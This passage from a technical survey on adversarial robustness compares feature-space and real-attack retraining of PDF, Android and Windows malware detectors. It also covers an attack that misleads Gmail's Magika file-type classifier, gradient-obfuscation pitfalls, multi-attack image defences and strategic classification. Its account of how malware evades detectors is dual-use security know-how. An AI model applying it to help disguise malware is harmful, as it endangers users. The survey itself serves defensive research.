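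This makes the detector more robust even though it makes the perturbation set smaller. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature records a script that runs on opening, and another records that the author's name is missing, which is common in malware because its writers don't bother to fill it in. Malicious files have the vector (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). A simulated attacker who can change both features turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and the retraining loop adds this vector to the training data, labeled as malware. No classifier can separate it from the harmless files. A real attacker can add an author's name but needs the script, so he can only reach (1, 0). If the simulated attacker has to keep the script too, the loop adds (1, 0), and the classifier learns to rely on the script.

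The same reasoning would explain why the detectors trained with conserved features also did better on unaltered files. For SL2013, the area under the ROC curve was above 99.9%, about the same as before retraining, whereas ordinary feature-space retraining had reduced detection at low false alarm rates.

Conserved features are hard to find from statistics alone. Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on SL2013's features with a penalty that left only eight in use, and only three of those were conserved. To include all the conserved ones, the classifier had to keep 510 features. A position that every PDF needs, such as its list of pages, doesn't help distinguish malicious files from harmless ones, but the attacker still can't remove it. So the researchers experimented on the files, deleting each object in turn and checking whether the malware still worked. If it didn't, they replaced the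 object with one from a harmless file and checked again. They marked a feature as conserved if both changes disabled the malware, and then combined the results, which sometimes differed between files.

An expert might skip this work and fix only the features that involve JavaScript, the language of most of the malicious scripts. This shorter list raised the share of files that resisted EvadeML from 87% to 100% on SL2013, but lowered it from 100% to 53% on Hidost. The choice of fixed features can evidently make a large difference, and a defender could not have known beforehand from the experiment which list to use.

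Tong and colleagues also tried classifying files using only the conserved features. The resulting classifier resisted EvadeML every time, but it wasn't accurate enough for practical use. When it flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of the malware.

### When training on a real attack isn't enough

When Tong and colleagues ran attacks other than EvadeML on the same detectors, the ranking largely reversed, which suggests that training on real attacks is not always the best choice, even for a defender who has the resources to do it.

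MalGAN uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. In most cases, the detectors retrained on EvadeML blocked 0% of MalGAN's attacks, although they had blocked nearly everything that EvadeML produced. The feature-space models with conserved features blocked 100% of MalGAN's attacks for all three detectors with binary features. Tong and colleagues count MalGAN as a real attack because someone could add the corresponding objects to a PDF, but they never built the PDFs. MalGAN works on feature vectors, which may favour detectors trained against changes to them.

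That objection doesn't apply to Mimicry+, which makes malicious PDFs resemble particular harmless ones and checks that they still work. Most of its files evaded the numerical PDFRate that had been retrained on EvadeML, but the versions retrained in feature space remained robust.

Reverse Mimicry inserts malicious code into a harmless PDF, much as Pierazzi and colleagues proposed for apps. It defeated most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML. A substantial share of its files also evaded the classifiers that used only conserved features, because the attack put scripts in positions that SL2013 and Hidost don't record. On Hidost, feature-space retraining with conserved features did nearly 20 percentage points better than conserved features alone, but no training method can make a detector respond to something its feature map leaves out.

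The last attack exploited a bug in the software that extracts PDFRate's features, which made the conserved features appear absent. A classifier that used only those features resisted 0% of the attacks. The numerical PDFRate retrained on EvadeML resisted about 30%, and both versions with ordinary feature-space retraining resisted 100%. Even the version trained with the conserved features fixed resisted 98%. It had evidently learned to use other evidence as well, but the method doesn't guarantee this, because the simulated attacker never removed the conserved features.

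A plausible explanation is that EvadeML tends to find the same few ways past a detector, so retraining on its output blocks only those, while a simulated attacker who can change almost any feature exposes the detector to a wider range of changes. Some of the difference may also come from the number and variety of examples. To save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious files during retraining, while the feature-space attack apparently started from all of the more than 5,000 malicious training files.

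In *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on three Android detectors, including DREBIN. They confirmed that feature-space retraining can fail against real edits, and in some cases it lowered the detection rate. The gap between the two kinds of retraining reached 96%. But they found that retraining on one real attack can protect against others. How well this protection generalises probably depends on how similar the attacks are. EvadeML and MalGAN work very differently, so there is no particular reason to expect a detector that has learned to recognise the results of one to recognise those of the other.

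### What decides whether the abstraction is good enough?

Real attacks are usually too slow for a defender to train on many of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that AIMED, which edits Windows malware and runs the result to check that it still works, needs about 45 seconds per example, while a gradient attack on the feature vector needs 0.002 seconds. They therefore asked when examples from feature-vector attacks can replace those from real attacks, and compared the two on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware.

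For text, the low-compute attack misspells words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, substitutes synonyms. For botnets, the low-compute attack ignores the constraints between features, which the realistic attack, FENCE, satisfies. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on inputs altered by the realistic attack. The final column measures how similar the directions of the two attacks' changes are, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

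| Task | Untreated | Trained on the cheap attack | Trained on the realistic attack | Similarity of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | .89 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | .92 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | .88 |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | .39 |

Training on unrealistic examples protected botnet classifiers as well as training on realistic ones did, but it helped only somewhat with text and did almost nothing for malware. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference for text or malware. The tests favour realistic training, because each classifier in the fourth column faces the same attack it was trained on. In the text experiments, though, training on TextFooler also protected better than training on misspellings against another synonym attack. The botnet result is weaker evidence than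 it looks, because FENCE changes feature vectors and nobody sent the altered traffic over a network.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that cheap examples help if they move in the same direction as realistic ones, travel a similar distance and change the same features. This fits the malware result but doesn't fully explain the others. The similarity of direction is about the same for film reviews as for botnet traffic. The distances match better for film reviews, yet the cheap examples protected the botnet detector completely and the review classifier only slightly. (The comparison is also rough because the text figures come from the classifier's internal representation of a sentence, and the botnet figures from the features themselves.)

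The range of the examples seems to explain the rest. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from one commonly used port, so a classifier that learned to tolerate changes to that feature had dealt with most of the problem. The synonym attack, by contrast, produced examples scattered over a much wider region than the misspellings did, about 70% more spread out on positive film reviews. The misspellings covered only part of the region the classifier had to defend.

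The malware experiment also included a feature-space attack that satisfies the known constraints for Windows programs. All of its examples passed the same constraint check as the real programs, but training on them left accuracy under attack at 75.8%, slightly below that of the untreated detector. The attack altered only features that describe how often each byte occurs, while the edits to real programs also changed features that record which system functions a program imports. So Δ(x) has to include the changes that real attackers make, even if every vector in it already looks possible.

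A larger distance limit wouldn't have solved this. On average, the real edits moved a malicious program 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program that the detector classified correctly, though a few extreme cases may dominate that average. The gradient attack moved it 0.02 times that distance. If Δ(x) contained every vector within the larger distance, it would also contain harmless programs, so no useful detector could withstand every change it allowed. Δ(x) instead needs to allow large changes to the features that edits can move and little or no change to the others.

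Conserved features and known relations between features can both be used to make Δ(x) better match the changes real attacks produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest learning such constraints from a sample of real attacks and adding them to the faster feature-space attack. To check the result, a defender can edit a sample of files, extract their features and count how many of the new vectors fall inside Δ(x). If many fall outside, the robust risk measured on Δ(x) is weak evidence of how the classifier will handle those attacks. Making 1,500 examples with AIMED takes about 19 hours at the speed Dyrmishi and colleagues report, which is slow if training has to be repeated after every attack but practical for a single check.

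### The file-type classifier in Gmail

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) shows that the abstraction can be adequate for one classifier and still leave the system exposed. Scanning every Gmail attachment with every malware detector would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies the file's type and then sends it to a suitable scanner. It identifies file types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google has published. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika instead of the malware scanners. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

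Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Its feature map does little more than select these bytes, so changing one of them changes one feature, with almost no side effects. The attacker only has to avoid the bytes that the file needs to open and work. In this respect Magika is more like an image classifier than like SL2013.

The attack on vectors therefore worked almost as well on files. When the altered files didn't have to work, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 sampled files from 113 types. For seven common formats, misidentifying 90% of files while keeping them all valid took 13 bytes. The attacker knew the network's exact parameters, because Gmail was using the published version.

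These figures measure misidentified file types, not undetected malware. Gmail has other defences, including rules based on file extensions, and the researchers demonstrated a complete bypass for only one malicious PDF. They chose a file that common antivirus programs didn't recognise, removed its extension and sent it to their own account. This shows that the bypass was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

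Training a new network and keeping its parameters secret gave limited protection. Attacks that were designed on one substitute network and changed ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time, and attackers who trained several substitutes succeeded considerably more often. Nasr and colleagues then developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time.

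Making the PDF scanner monotone, or retraining it with conserved features, would not have helped detect a file that never reached it. For a system like Gmail's, the loss in the formula at the start of this section must cover the whole pipeline, from the attachment to the final verdict, and $R(z)$ must include edits that only serve to send the file to the wrong scanner.

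## What happens when the attacker is stronger than the one used in training?

A defender who trains on simulated attacks can overlook a successful evasion in two ways. The simulated attacker may search its perturbation set badly, or the set may leave out changes that a real attacker can make. Let $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ be the set used in training, $\Delta_{\text{real}}$ the larger set of vectors that a real attacker can reach, and $\hat x$ the worst vector that the simulated attacker finds. Writing $L(x')$ for $L(\theta,x',y)$, training underestimates the worst loss on an input by

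$$\max_{\Delta_{\text{real}}}L(x') - L(\hat x) \;=\; \underbrace{\Big[\max_{\Delta_{\text{train}}}L(x') - L(\hat x)\Big]}_{\text{weak search}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big[\max_{\Delta_{\text{real}}}L(x') - \max_{\Delta_{\text{train}}}L(x')\Big]}_{\text{missing edits}}$$

Suppose a malicious app scores 2.0 above a detector's threshold, and the attacker can add three pieces of code. Piece A lowers the score by 0.8. Pieces B and C each raise it by 0.1 on their own, but together they lower it by 2.5. An attacker who always adds the piece that lowers the score most will add A, find that neither B nor C helps, and stop at 1.2. An attacker who searches more thoroughly will find that adding B and C together gets the app past the detector. But even an exhaustive search over A, B and C would miss a piece D, discovered later, that lowers the score by 3.

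### Defences that only hid the gradient

The best-known cases of weak search come from image classifiers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine unproven defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on depriving the attack of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, using better attacks that stayed within the limits each defence's inventors had set.

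One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing whether it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that relies on it cannot use it to find a better change. The inventors designed a special attack for such inputs and used it for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they reported 80% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.031.

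Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if each abrupt step were a gradual slope, and accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 47% for a network with ordinary adversarial training and no encoding. The encoding had made the classifier less robust because it weakened the attack that generated the training examples.

In the inventors' own results, attacks prepared on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the classifier reduced it only to 80%. This was a warning sign, because extra knowledge can't hurt an attacker who searches properly. Athalye and colleagues list four other signs of a hidden gradient: a single step beats repeated steps, random guessing finds evasions that the gradient attack misses, a larger budget doesn't help, and an unlimited budget doesn't bring success on every input.

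Researchers soon began to treat these five signs as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that a defence can hide its gradient without showing them. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network, which often work mainly by confusing the attack. (Randomised smoothing also adds noise, but its certificate rests on a proof and doesn't depend on any attack failing.)

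### What a convincing test requires

Testers now try to break a defence with an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one designed after the defence is complete, by someone who uses everything they know about it and respects only the limits in the attack model. Computing time shouldn't be one of those limits, since making each attack ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes tests with unadapted attacks as being of "very limited utility", even if the attacks are the best available, because they were tuned against older defences.

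How testers combine results from different attacks also matters. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on a different 30. The classifier's accuracy is 70% against each attack alone, but only 40% against an attacker who tries both. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as misclassified if any attack succeeds on it.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, but the tests were often inadequate. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some of their attacks optimised a quantity that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could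 have failed. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone, as with thermometer encoding.

Later work has partly contradicted the conclusion that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that builds an attack for each defence from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more evasions than AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks at the time, and it did about as well or better on the others. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked language models to produce the whole attack. One model broke 75% of textbook-style defences but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Those figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current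 models can do. A successful automated attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but a person who studies a defence may still break it after automated attacks fail.

### The same edits, better used

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of weak search on Android malware detectors. They gave every attack the same set of possible edits, so any difference in success would come from how the attack used them. Each edit copies a piece of code from a harmless app into a malicious one, as in APG, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. APG searches greedily, always picking the piece that appears to help most. REPLICANT instead trains a neural network by trial and error to choose a sequence of edits, and the network can apply what it has learned to apps outside its training data.

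In one experiment, the attacker saw only the target's verdicts and prepared its attack on a substitute detector. REPLICANT got 78.8% of the initially detected malware past the target within twenty queries, compared with 65.2% for APG. Choosing the edits at random achieved 59.4%, so the edits themselves, rather than how they were chosen, accounted for much of the success.

McFadden and colleagues retrained seven detectors for 15 rounds using the loop described earlier, with either APG or REPLICANT as the simulated attacker. They then tested every detector against both attacks, giving each attack full access to the detector and the same 3,143 pieces of code used in training. The table shows the attack success rates.

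| Detector | Trained on APG: APG succeeds | Trained on APG: REPLICANT succeeds | Trained on REPLICANT: APG succeeds | Trained on REPLICANT: REPLICANT succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Sec-SVM | 49.3% | 48.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| Random forest | 7.8% | 77.4% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| DeepDrebin | 13.6% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| RAMDA | 19.6% | 86.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
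| HCC | 46.6% | 25.7% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| DRMD | 12.2% | 86.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| Average | 35.6% | 62.4% | 16.3% | 9.9% |

The random forest, RAMDA and DRMD are the clearest examples of detectors trained against an attack that searches poorly. A defender who both trained and tested them on APG would have seen the attack succeed 8% to 20% of the time and might have been satisfied. REPLICANT evaded the same detectors about 80% of the time without using any edits unavailable to APG. The PDF detectors that resisted little except their own training attack had a similar weakness, but the attacks on them also differed in the changes they could make.

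The linear SVM's result needs a different explanation, because 15 rounds of training on APG did nothing to stop APG itself. APG's greedy search was probably finding strong attacks, since greedy search works well against a linear detector, whose score is a simple sum. But APG always makes the same choice in the same situation, so each round concentrates on a small group of edits, as McFadden and colleagues note. The detector may learn to discount those pieces of code and still treat thousands of others as signs of a benign app. REPLICANT contributes every successful app it produces while it is still learning, including those from early attempts when it chose edits poorly, which exposes the detector to many more combinations. It may also contribute more examples in total, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their variety.

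REPLICANT isn't the strongest possible attacker either. After training on it, HCC let through 18.2% of REPLICANT's attacks but 51.2% of APG's. Both attacks could make the same edits, so REPLICANT must have missed evasions for at least 33% of the apps. A defender who quoted 18.2% as HCC's worst case would repeat the mistake made with thermometer encoding. This weakness is easy to miss in APG's average of 16.3% across classifiers, almost half of which comes from HCC.

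The better protection lowered the detectors' average F-measure. In the first month after training, it was .804 for untreated detectors, .773 after training on APG and .748 after training on REPLICANT. Sec-SVM dropped from .787 to .608 and DRMD from .768 to .659, while the random forest, HCC and DeepDrebin lost very little or nothing. A defender could therefore get most of the benefit with little loss in F-measure by choosing a suitable detector. After REPLICANT training, the random forest had both the highest initial F-measure of the seven detectors, at .818, and the lowest attack success rates.

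### When the attacker gains new edits

To isolate the effect of missing edits, McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with only half of the code pieces. They first tested the detectors against attackers with the same half, then gave the attackers the remaining pieces in five steps.

| Detectors trained on | REPLICANT succeeds with the training half | REPLICANT succeeds with all the pieces |
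|---|---|---|
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% |
| REPLICANT | 8.7% | 91.3% |

REPLICANT succeeded only 9.9% of the time when the complete list was available in training. When only half the list was available, thorough training initially looked just as effective, but it failed almost completely once the attacker had the other half as well. Its advantage over training on APG shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5.

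The new edits used the same technique as before, adding more pieces of code from harmless apps to the malware. Real attackers can collect such code from any app store, so a defender who trains on a fixed list should expect the list to become outdated. A monotone detector avoids this particular failure because its proof also covers unlisted additions, as long as they don't lower any feature's value.

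Training can also leave out changes an attacker can make because the assumed budget is too small. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a Windows detector that classifies programs as images. They trained it against gradient attacks that could shift every pixel by up to ε, then tested it against shifts of up to 4ε. At a 2% false alarm rate, the best version missed 70% of the larger attacks, while a version trained on the larger budget missed 9%. The drop can be so steep because, in the formula for a linear classifier, four times the budget removes four times as much margin.

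They also compared gradient attacks on the picture with MalGuise, which edits the program file while keeping it working. Training on either gave no dependable protection against the other. Detectors trained on MalGuise failed against every gradient attack, but the pictures those attacks produce may not correspond to any working program. Training on gradient attacks did not consistently reduce MalGuise's success, which is more worrying for a defender. But MalGuise had succeeded only 13% of the time against the detector without adversarial training, so there was little room for improvement.

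### Several kinds of change to an image

In image classification, researchers can easily define new types of change and measure how far protection extends to them. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested the defences of the time on attacks that their training hadn't included and found little robustness.

An obvious response is to train on several types of attack at once. The appropriate measure is then union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right under every attack. *S2O* (2026) points out that this can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term differently. It reports a CIFAR-10 network trained against two types of attack, one with a limit on the change to each pixel and one with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change. The network's accuracy was 53.29% under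 the first and 68.07% under the second. The paper's "union" figure of 60.68% is the average of the two, but the share of images classified correctly under both attacks is at most 53.29%.

Those two attacks are fairly similar, since both make small changes to individual pixels. In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) combined small pixel changes with shifts in the colours of the whole image. They used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories and is harder to classify. TaFD is their own method, while RAMP and MNG are earlier methods for training against several attacks. The last column follows from the other two.

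| Method | Accuracy under pixel changes | Accuracy under colour shifts | Highest possible union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 4.7% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 13.6% |

RAMP was as accurate under pixel changes as a network trained only on them, but colour shifts defeated it almost every time. MNG had the opposite problem. Xie and colleagues explain the conflict using the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image. A pixel change of small length ε can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. A colour shift can raise it only through the part of $g$ that points in a colour direction, so that part must be zero for the network to ignore colour. But the network must still respond to whatever distinguishes the categories, which may include colour.

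For example, suppose an image has two coordinates, the first being colour, and the categories differ in the direction $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the network's gradient $g$ must satisfy $g\cdot u \ge 1$ to tell them apart, the shortest suitable gradient is $u$ itself, with length 1. If the colour part must also be zero, the shortest is $(0, 1.25)$, so ignoring colour makes the network 25% more sensitive to small pixel changes. This argument holds only for small changes, and the colour attacks are large, so it explains why the two goals conflict but doesn't show how severe the conflict is.

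TaFD reduces the conflict by predicting which kind of attack produced an image and sending the image to a part of the network trained for that kind. The switch between parts has no usable gradient, much like thermometer encoding, so Xie and colleagues attacked it with the same sort of smooth approximation that Athalye's group had used. That is the right precaution, but the history of such defences is a reason to wait for independent tests. TaFD also requires the types of attack to be known in advance, and even then it classified at most about one image in seven correctly when the attacker could choose between them.

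### How far does varied training carry over?

A defender may not need to foresee every attack if the training attacks are varied enough. The REPLICANT results support this for attacks that search among known edits in new ways, since training on REPLICANT protected against APG better on average than training on APG itself.

Adversarial training protects much less against unfamiliar edits. REPLICANT almost always evaded detectors without this training. Training on all the edits lowered its success rate by about 90 percentage points, but training on varied attacks that used only half the edits lowered it by about 9 points when the attacker could use all of them, roughly a tenth as much.

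For images, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tried to improve this carry-over directly. Let $h(x)$ be the scores that a network gives to the possible categories, and let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the perturbation sets of two attacks. They prove that, with high probability, the difference between the expected losses under the two attacks is at most

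$$\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert\Big)+D$$

where $M$ depends on the loss function and $D$ shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, robustness to one implies similar robustness to the other. Dai and colleagues therefore add a penalty to training for the largest movement that the known attack can cause.

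The bound also contains a term for the unknown attack, which nobody can measure before the attack exists, so the bound gives a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee protection. In the main experiments, with attacks that alter pixels, bend the image or change its colours, the penalty raised union accuracy by 5.48 percentage points over the same procedure without it. That is a useful gain for little extra computation, but far too small to make up for not knowing the attack. A later section covers methods that train over a range of possible attackers.

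### Keeping a detector robust as malware changes

A defender who can't anticipate new edits can still respond to them quickly. Dai and colleagues formalize this requirement with two limits on a deployed classifier's loss. The loss must stay below the lower limit for all attacks that have been known for some time. When a new attack appears, the loss may rise to the higher limit during a fixed grace period, but must be back below the lower limit when the period ends. Retraining from scratch may take too long, and fine-tuning on the new attack alone can destroy robustness to the old ones. Their penalty also reduces this forgetting.

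Malware detectors need regular updates anyway, because both malware and harmless software change, which researchers call drift. McFadden and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining their detectors over three years. Ordinary updating meant labelling 400 newly collected apps each month and retraining. Robust updating added a round of REPLICANT attacks on each month's new malware.

| Maintenance | F-measure over three years | Success of the attacker with full access |
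|---|---|---|
| None | .267 | 99.9% |
| Ordinary updates | .498 | 98.2% |
| Initial training on REPLICANT, no updates | .295 | 0.1% |
| Initial training on REPLICANT, ordinary updates | .479 | 19.4% |
| Initial training on REPLICANT, robust updates | .490 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F-measure but hardly reduced the attacker's success. When applied to a hardened detector, they removed part of its protection. Robust updates avoided almost all of that loss. On an untreated detector, they scored only .008 below ordinary updates.

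Attacking more of the training data doesn't always help. Li, Akil and Bertino updated their Windows detector each month with a fixed collection of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. Applying MalGuise's edits to only the new malware cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1%, and the detector still caught nearly as much unaltered malware. Applying them to the old malware as well cut the success rate to 3.2%, but the detector caught 32 to 44 percentage points less unaltered malware, and each update took 18.4 hours instead of about 46 minutes.

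The Android figures of 0.1% and 0.6% are optimistic because the attackers in that experiment were fixed. They had learned to evade detectors from the original training period and didn't adapt to the hardening or the monthly updates. When McFadden and colleagues trained a fresh REPLICANT attacker against the hardened detectors, its success rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the fixed one. The robust updates have not yet been tested against an attacker who relearns each month and might also have collected new code in the meantime.

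## What if changing a feature also changes the right answer?

The defences described so far keep the correct label $y$ fixed while the attacker changes $x$. This is right for disguised malware but can be wrong for a loan applicant whose income has really risen.

### A stricter threshold

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. Parents who hear about this can buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a problem now known by the same name, in which the people being classified spend money or effort to change their features and get a better verdict.

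They model it as a Stackelberg game, like Brückner and Scheffer's model of spam. The school publishes a classifier $f$, which outputs +1 to accept and −1 to reject. A family with features $x$ then chooses the response

$$r_f(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\ \big[f(x') - c(x,x')\big]$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $x'$. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected family makes a change if it can get accepted for less than 2. The school wants $f(r_f(x))$ to equal $h(x)$, the correct verdict on the family's original features.

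Suppose the suitable children are those whose homes had more than 100 books before anyone knew the rule, and each extra book costs a family 0.04. A family will then buy up to 50 books. If the school requires 100, every family that started with more than 50 gets in. If it requires 150, only the families that started with more than 100 will buy enough to reach the threshold, and every decision is correct. The school therefore does best by raising its threshold by the number of books families are willing to buy. However, suitable families with fewer than 150 books then have to buy more to get a place they already deserved.

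With several features, the same reasoning works if every feature vector has a price $g(x)$ and the cost of a change is the increase in price, or zero if the price falls. Two families with the same $g(x)$ can reach the same vectors at the same cost, so no classifier can treat them differently once they respond. The school can therefore use a threshold on $g$ alone without losing accuracy, and it can find a good threshold by counting errors on past cases. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this method gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any classifier can achieve. That accuracy may still be poor if $g$ is only weakly related to suitability.

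They show that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard for arbitrary costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no fast algorithm can find even a local optimum in every case, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

Scoring the school against $h(x)$ makes sense for unread books, which don't make a child a better pupil, but less sense for features that affect the outcome.

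### Gaming and improvement

Suppose applicants repay a loan if their income is at least 40 (in thousands), and each will raise the figure by up to 10 if that gets them the loan. If they do it by forging payslips, the lender should require 50, as in the school example. If they do it by earning more, a threshold of 40 produces no errors, because everyone who started between 30 and 40 now earns 40 and repays. Hardt's scoring rule and the robust risk would both count those approvals as errors.

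A lender using a threshold of 50 would also make no mistakes. But it would refuse people who started between 30 and 40, who could have become good borrowers, and require those who started between 40 and 50 to earn more than they need to. A lender that looks only at its error rate would not notice the difference.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a classifier $f$ brings about as

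$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \text{ after people respond to } f\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome. The first term is a counterfactual. It asks what would happen to the same people if they made the changes that $f$ rewards and everything those changes don't affect stayed as it was. If $I(f)$ is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Because this is an average, a classifier with a positive $I(f)$ may still lead many individuals to game it.

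The main example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy encourages improvement. If good engineers just tend to contribute more, the policy leads to more contributions without improving anyone's skill. The company's records of past applicants could look the same in both cases.

A company might try to avoid gaming by using only causal features, but Miller and colleagues show that this rule of thumb is unreliable. One can read their counterexample as a chain in which practice improves skill and skill improves a test score. The employer looks only at the score, which has no effect on skill. Let $a_x$ and $a_z$ be the amounts by which an applicant raises practice and score, at a cost of

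$$\tfrac12\big(a_x^2 - a_x a_z + 1.25\,a_z^2\big)$$

The negative middle term makes it less costly to raise the score and practice together than to raise the score alone. The applicant's best response is to raise the score by 1 and practice by 0.5, so average skill also rises by 0.5. If the cost were $\tfrac12(a_x^2 + a_z^2)$, she would raise only the score, perhaps by memorising answers, and her skill wouldn't change. Whether a classifier encourages improvement therefore depends on people's costs as well as the causal graph.

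### Why good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues also prove that nobody can reliably design such incentives from past records alone. Their proof considers a procedure that takes any set of records and any cost function, and either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Suppose we know that open-source contributions and skill are directly connected, but not which affects the other. We run the procedure with skill as the outcome and a cost function that lets people change only their contributions. If contributions build skill, the procedure returns a classifier. If the arrow points the other way, changing contributions can't raise skill, so the procedure reports that no such classifier exists. Repeating this for each connection reveals the direction of every arrow in the graph.

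Observational data generally can't determine those directions, so the procedure must rely on another source of causal knowledge. The proof assumes that whenever A affects B, some change to A raises the average of B. This assumption can fail, for example if A makes B more variable without changing its average.

Miller and colleagues note that the theorem isn't a hardness result, since experiments can reveal causal directions. It also concerns a procedure that works for every cost function, whereas a lender only needs to understand the features it uses, and it can know without an experiment that income helps people repay. Other cases are less obvious. Miller and colleagues cite a field study which found that rewarding employees for punctuality was not a good way to raise productivity, though it sounds like one.

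### Two ways the data can shift

A lender may care only about accuracy, not about whether applicants improve. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows that the lender still has to know which features are causal, because people's responses change the data differently for causal and non-causal features.

Suppose 100 applicants score 45 on some feature and 40% of them would repay, while another 100 score 50 and 80% would repay. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, so the first group raises its score to 50. If the feature is spurious, such as the answers to a questionnaire about budgeting, that group is as likely to default as before, and the repayment rate at a score of 50 falls from 80% to 60%. Collecting more data after the change doesn't help the lender separate the two groups, because their features are now identical. But a lender that has the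 old data and knows how hard it is for people to raise their scores can calculate the drop to 60% in advance.

If the feature is causal and the change is real, the newcomers take on the repayment rate of the group they join, so 80% of all 200 repay. The number of people at each score changes but the repayment rate at that score does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's proof requires the unobserved causes of repayment to be independent of the feature. For example, if people on low incomes also tend to have no savings, fewer than 80% of the newcomers will repay, because a pay rise won't immediately give them savings.

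With causal features, the difficulty is that people may move to values that were rare in the old data, where the lender has little idea what will happen. Horowitz and Rosenfeld therefore train a classifier over several rounds. In each round, they predict how people will respond and what their new outcomes will be, then use the results to correct the predictions. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after people respond, compared with two simpler methods.

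| Training method | Card fraud data | Spam data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 75.4% |
| Expects responses, assumes fixed outcomes | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Expects responses and changed outcomes | 87.8% | 92.7% |

The method that assumed fixed outcomes overestimated its accuracy on the spam data, at 91.2% instead of the true 84.0%. The researchers had made one causal feature helpful in moderation but harmful in excess. Because the method rewarded higher values of that feature, 7.2% of users moved from the good class to the bad one.

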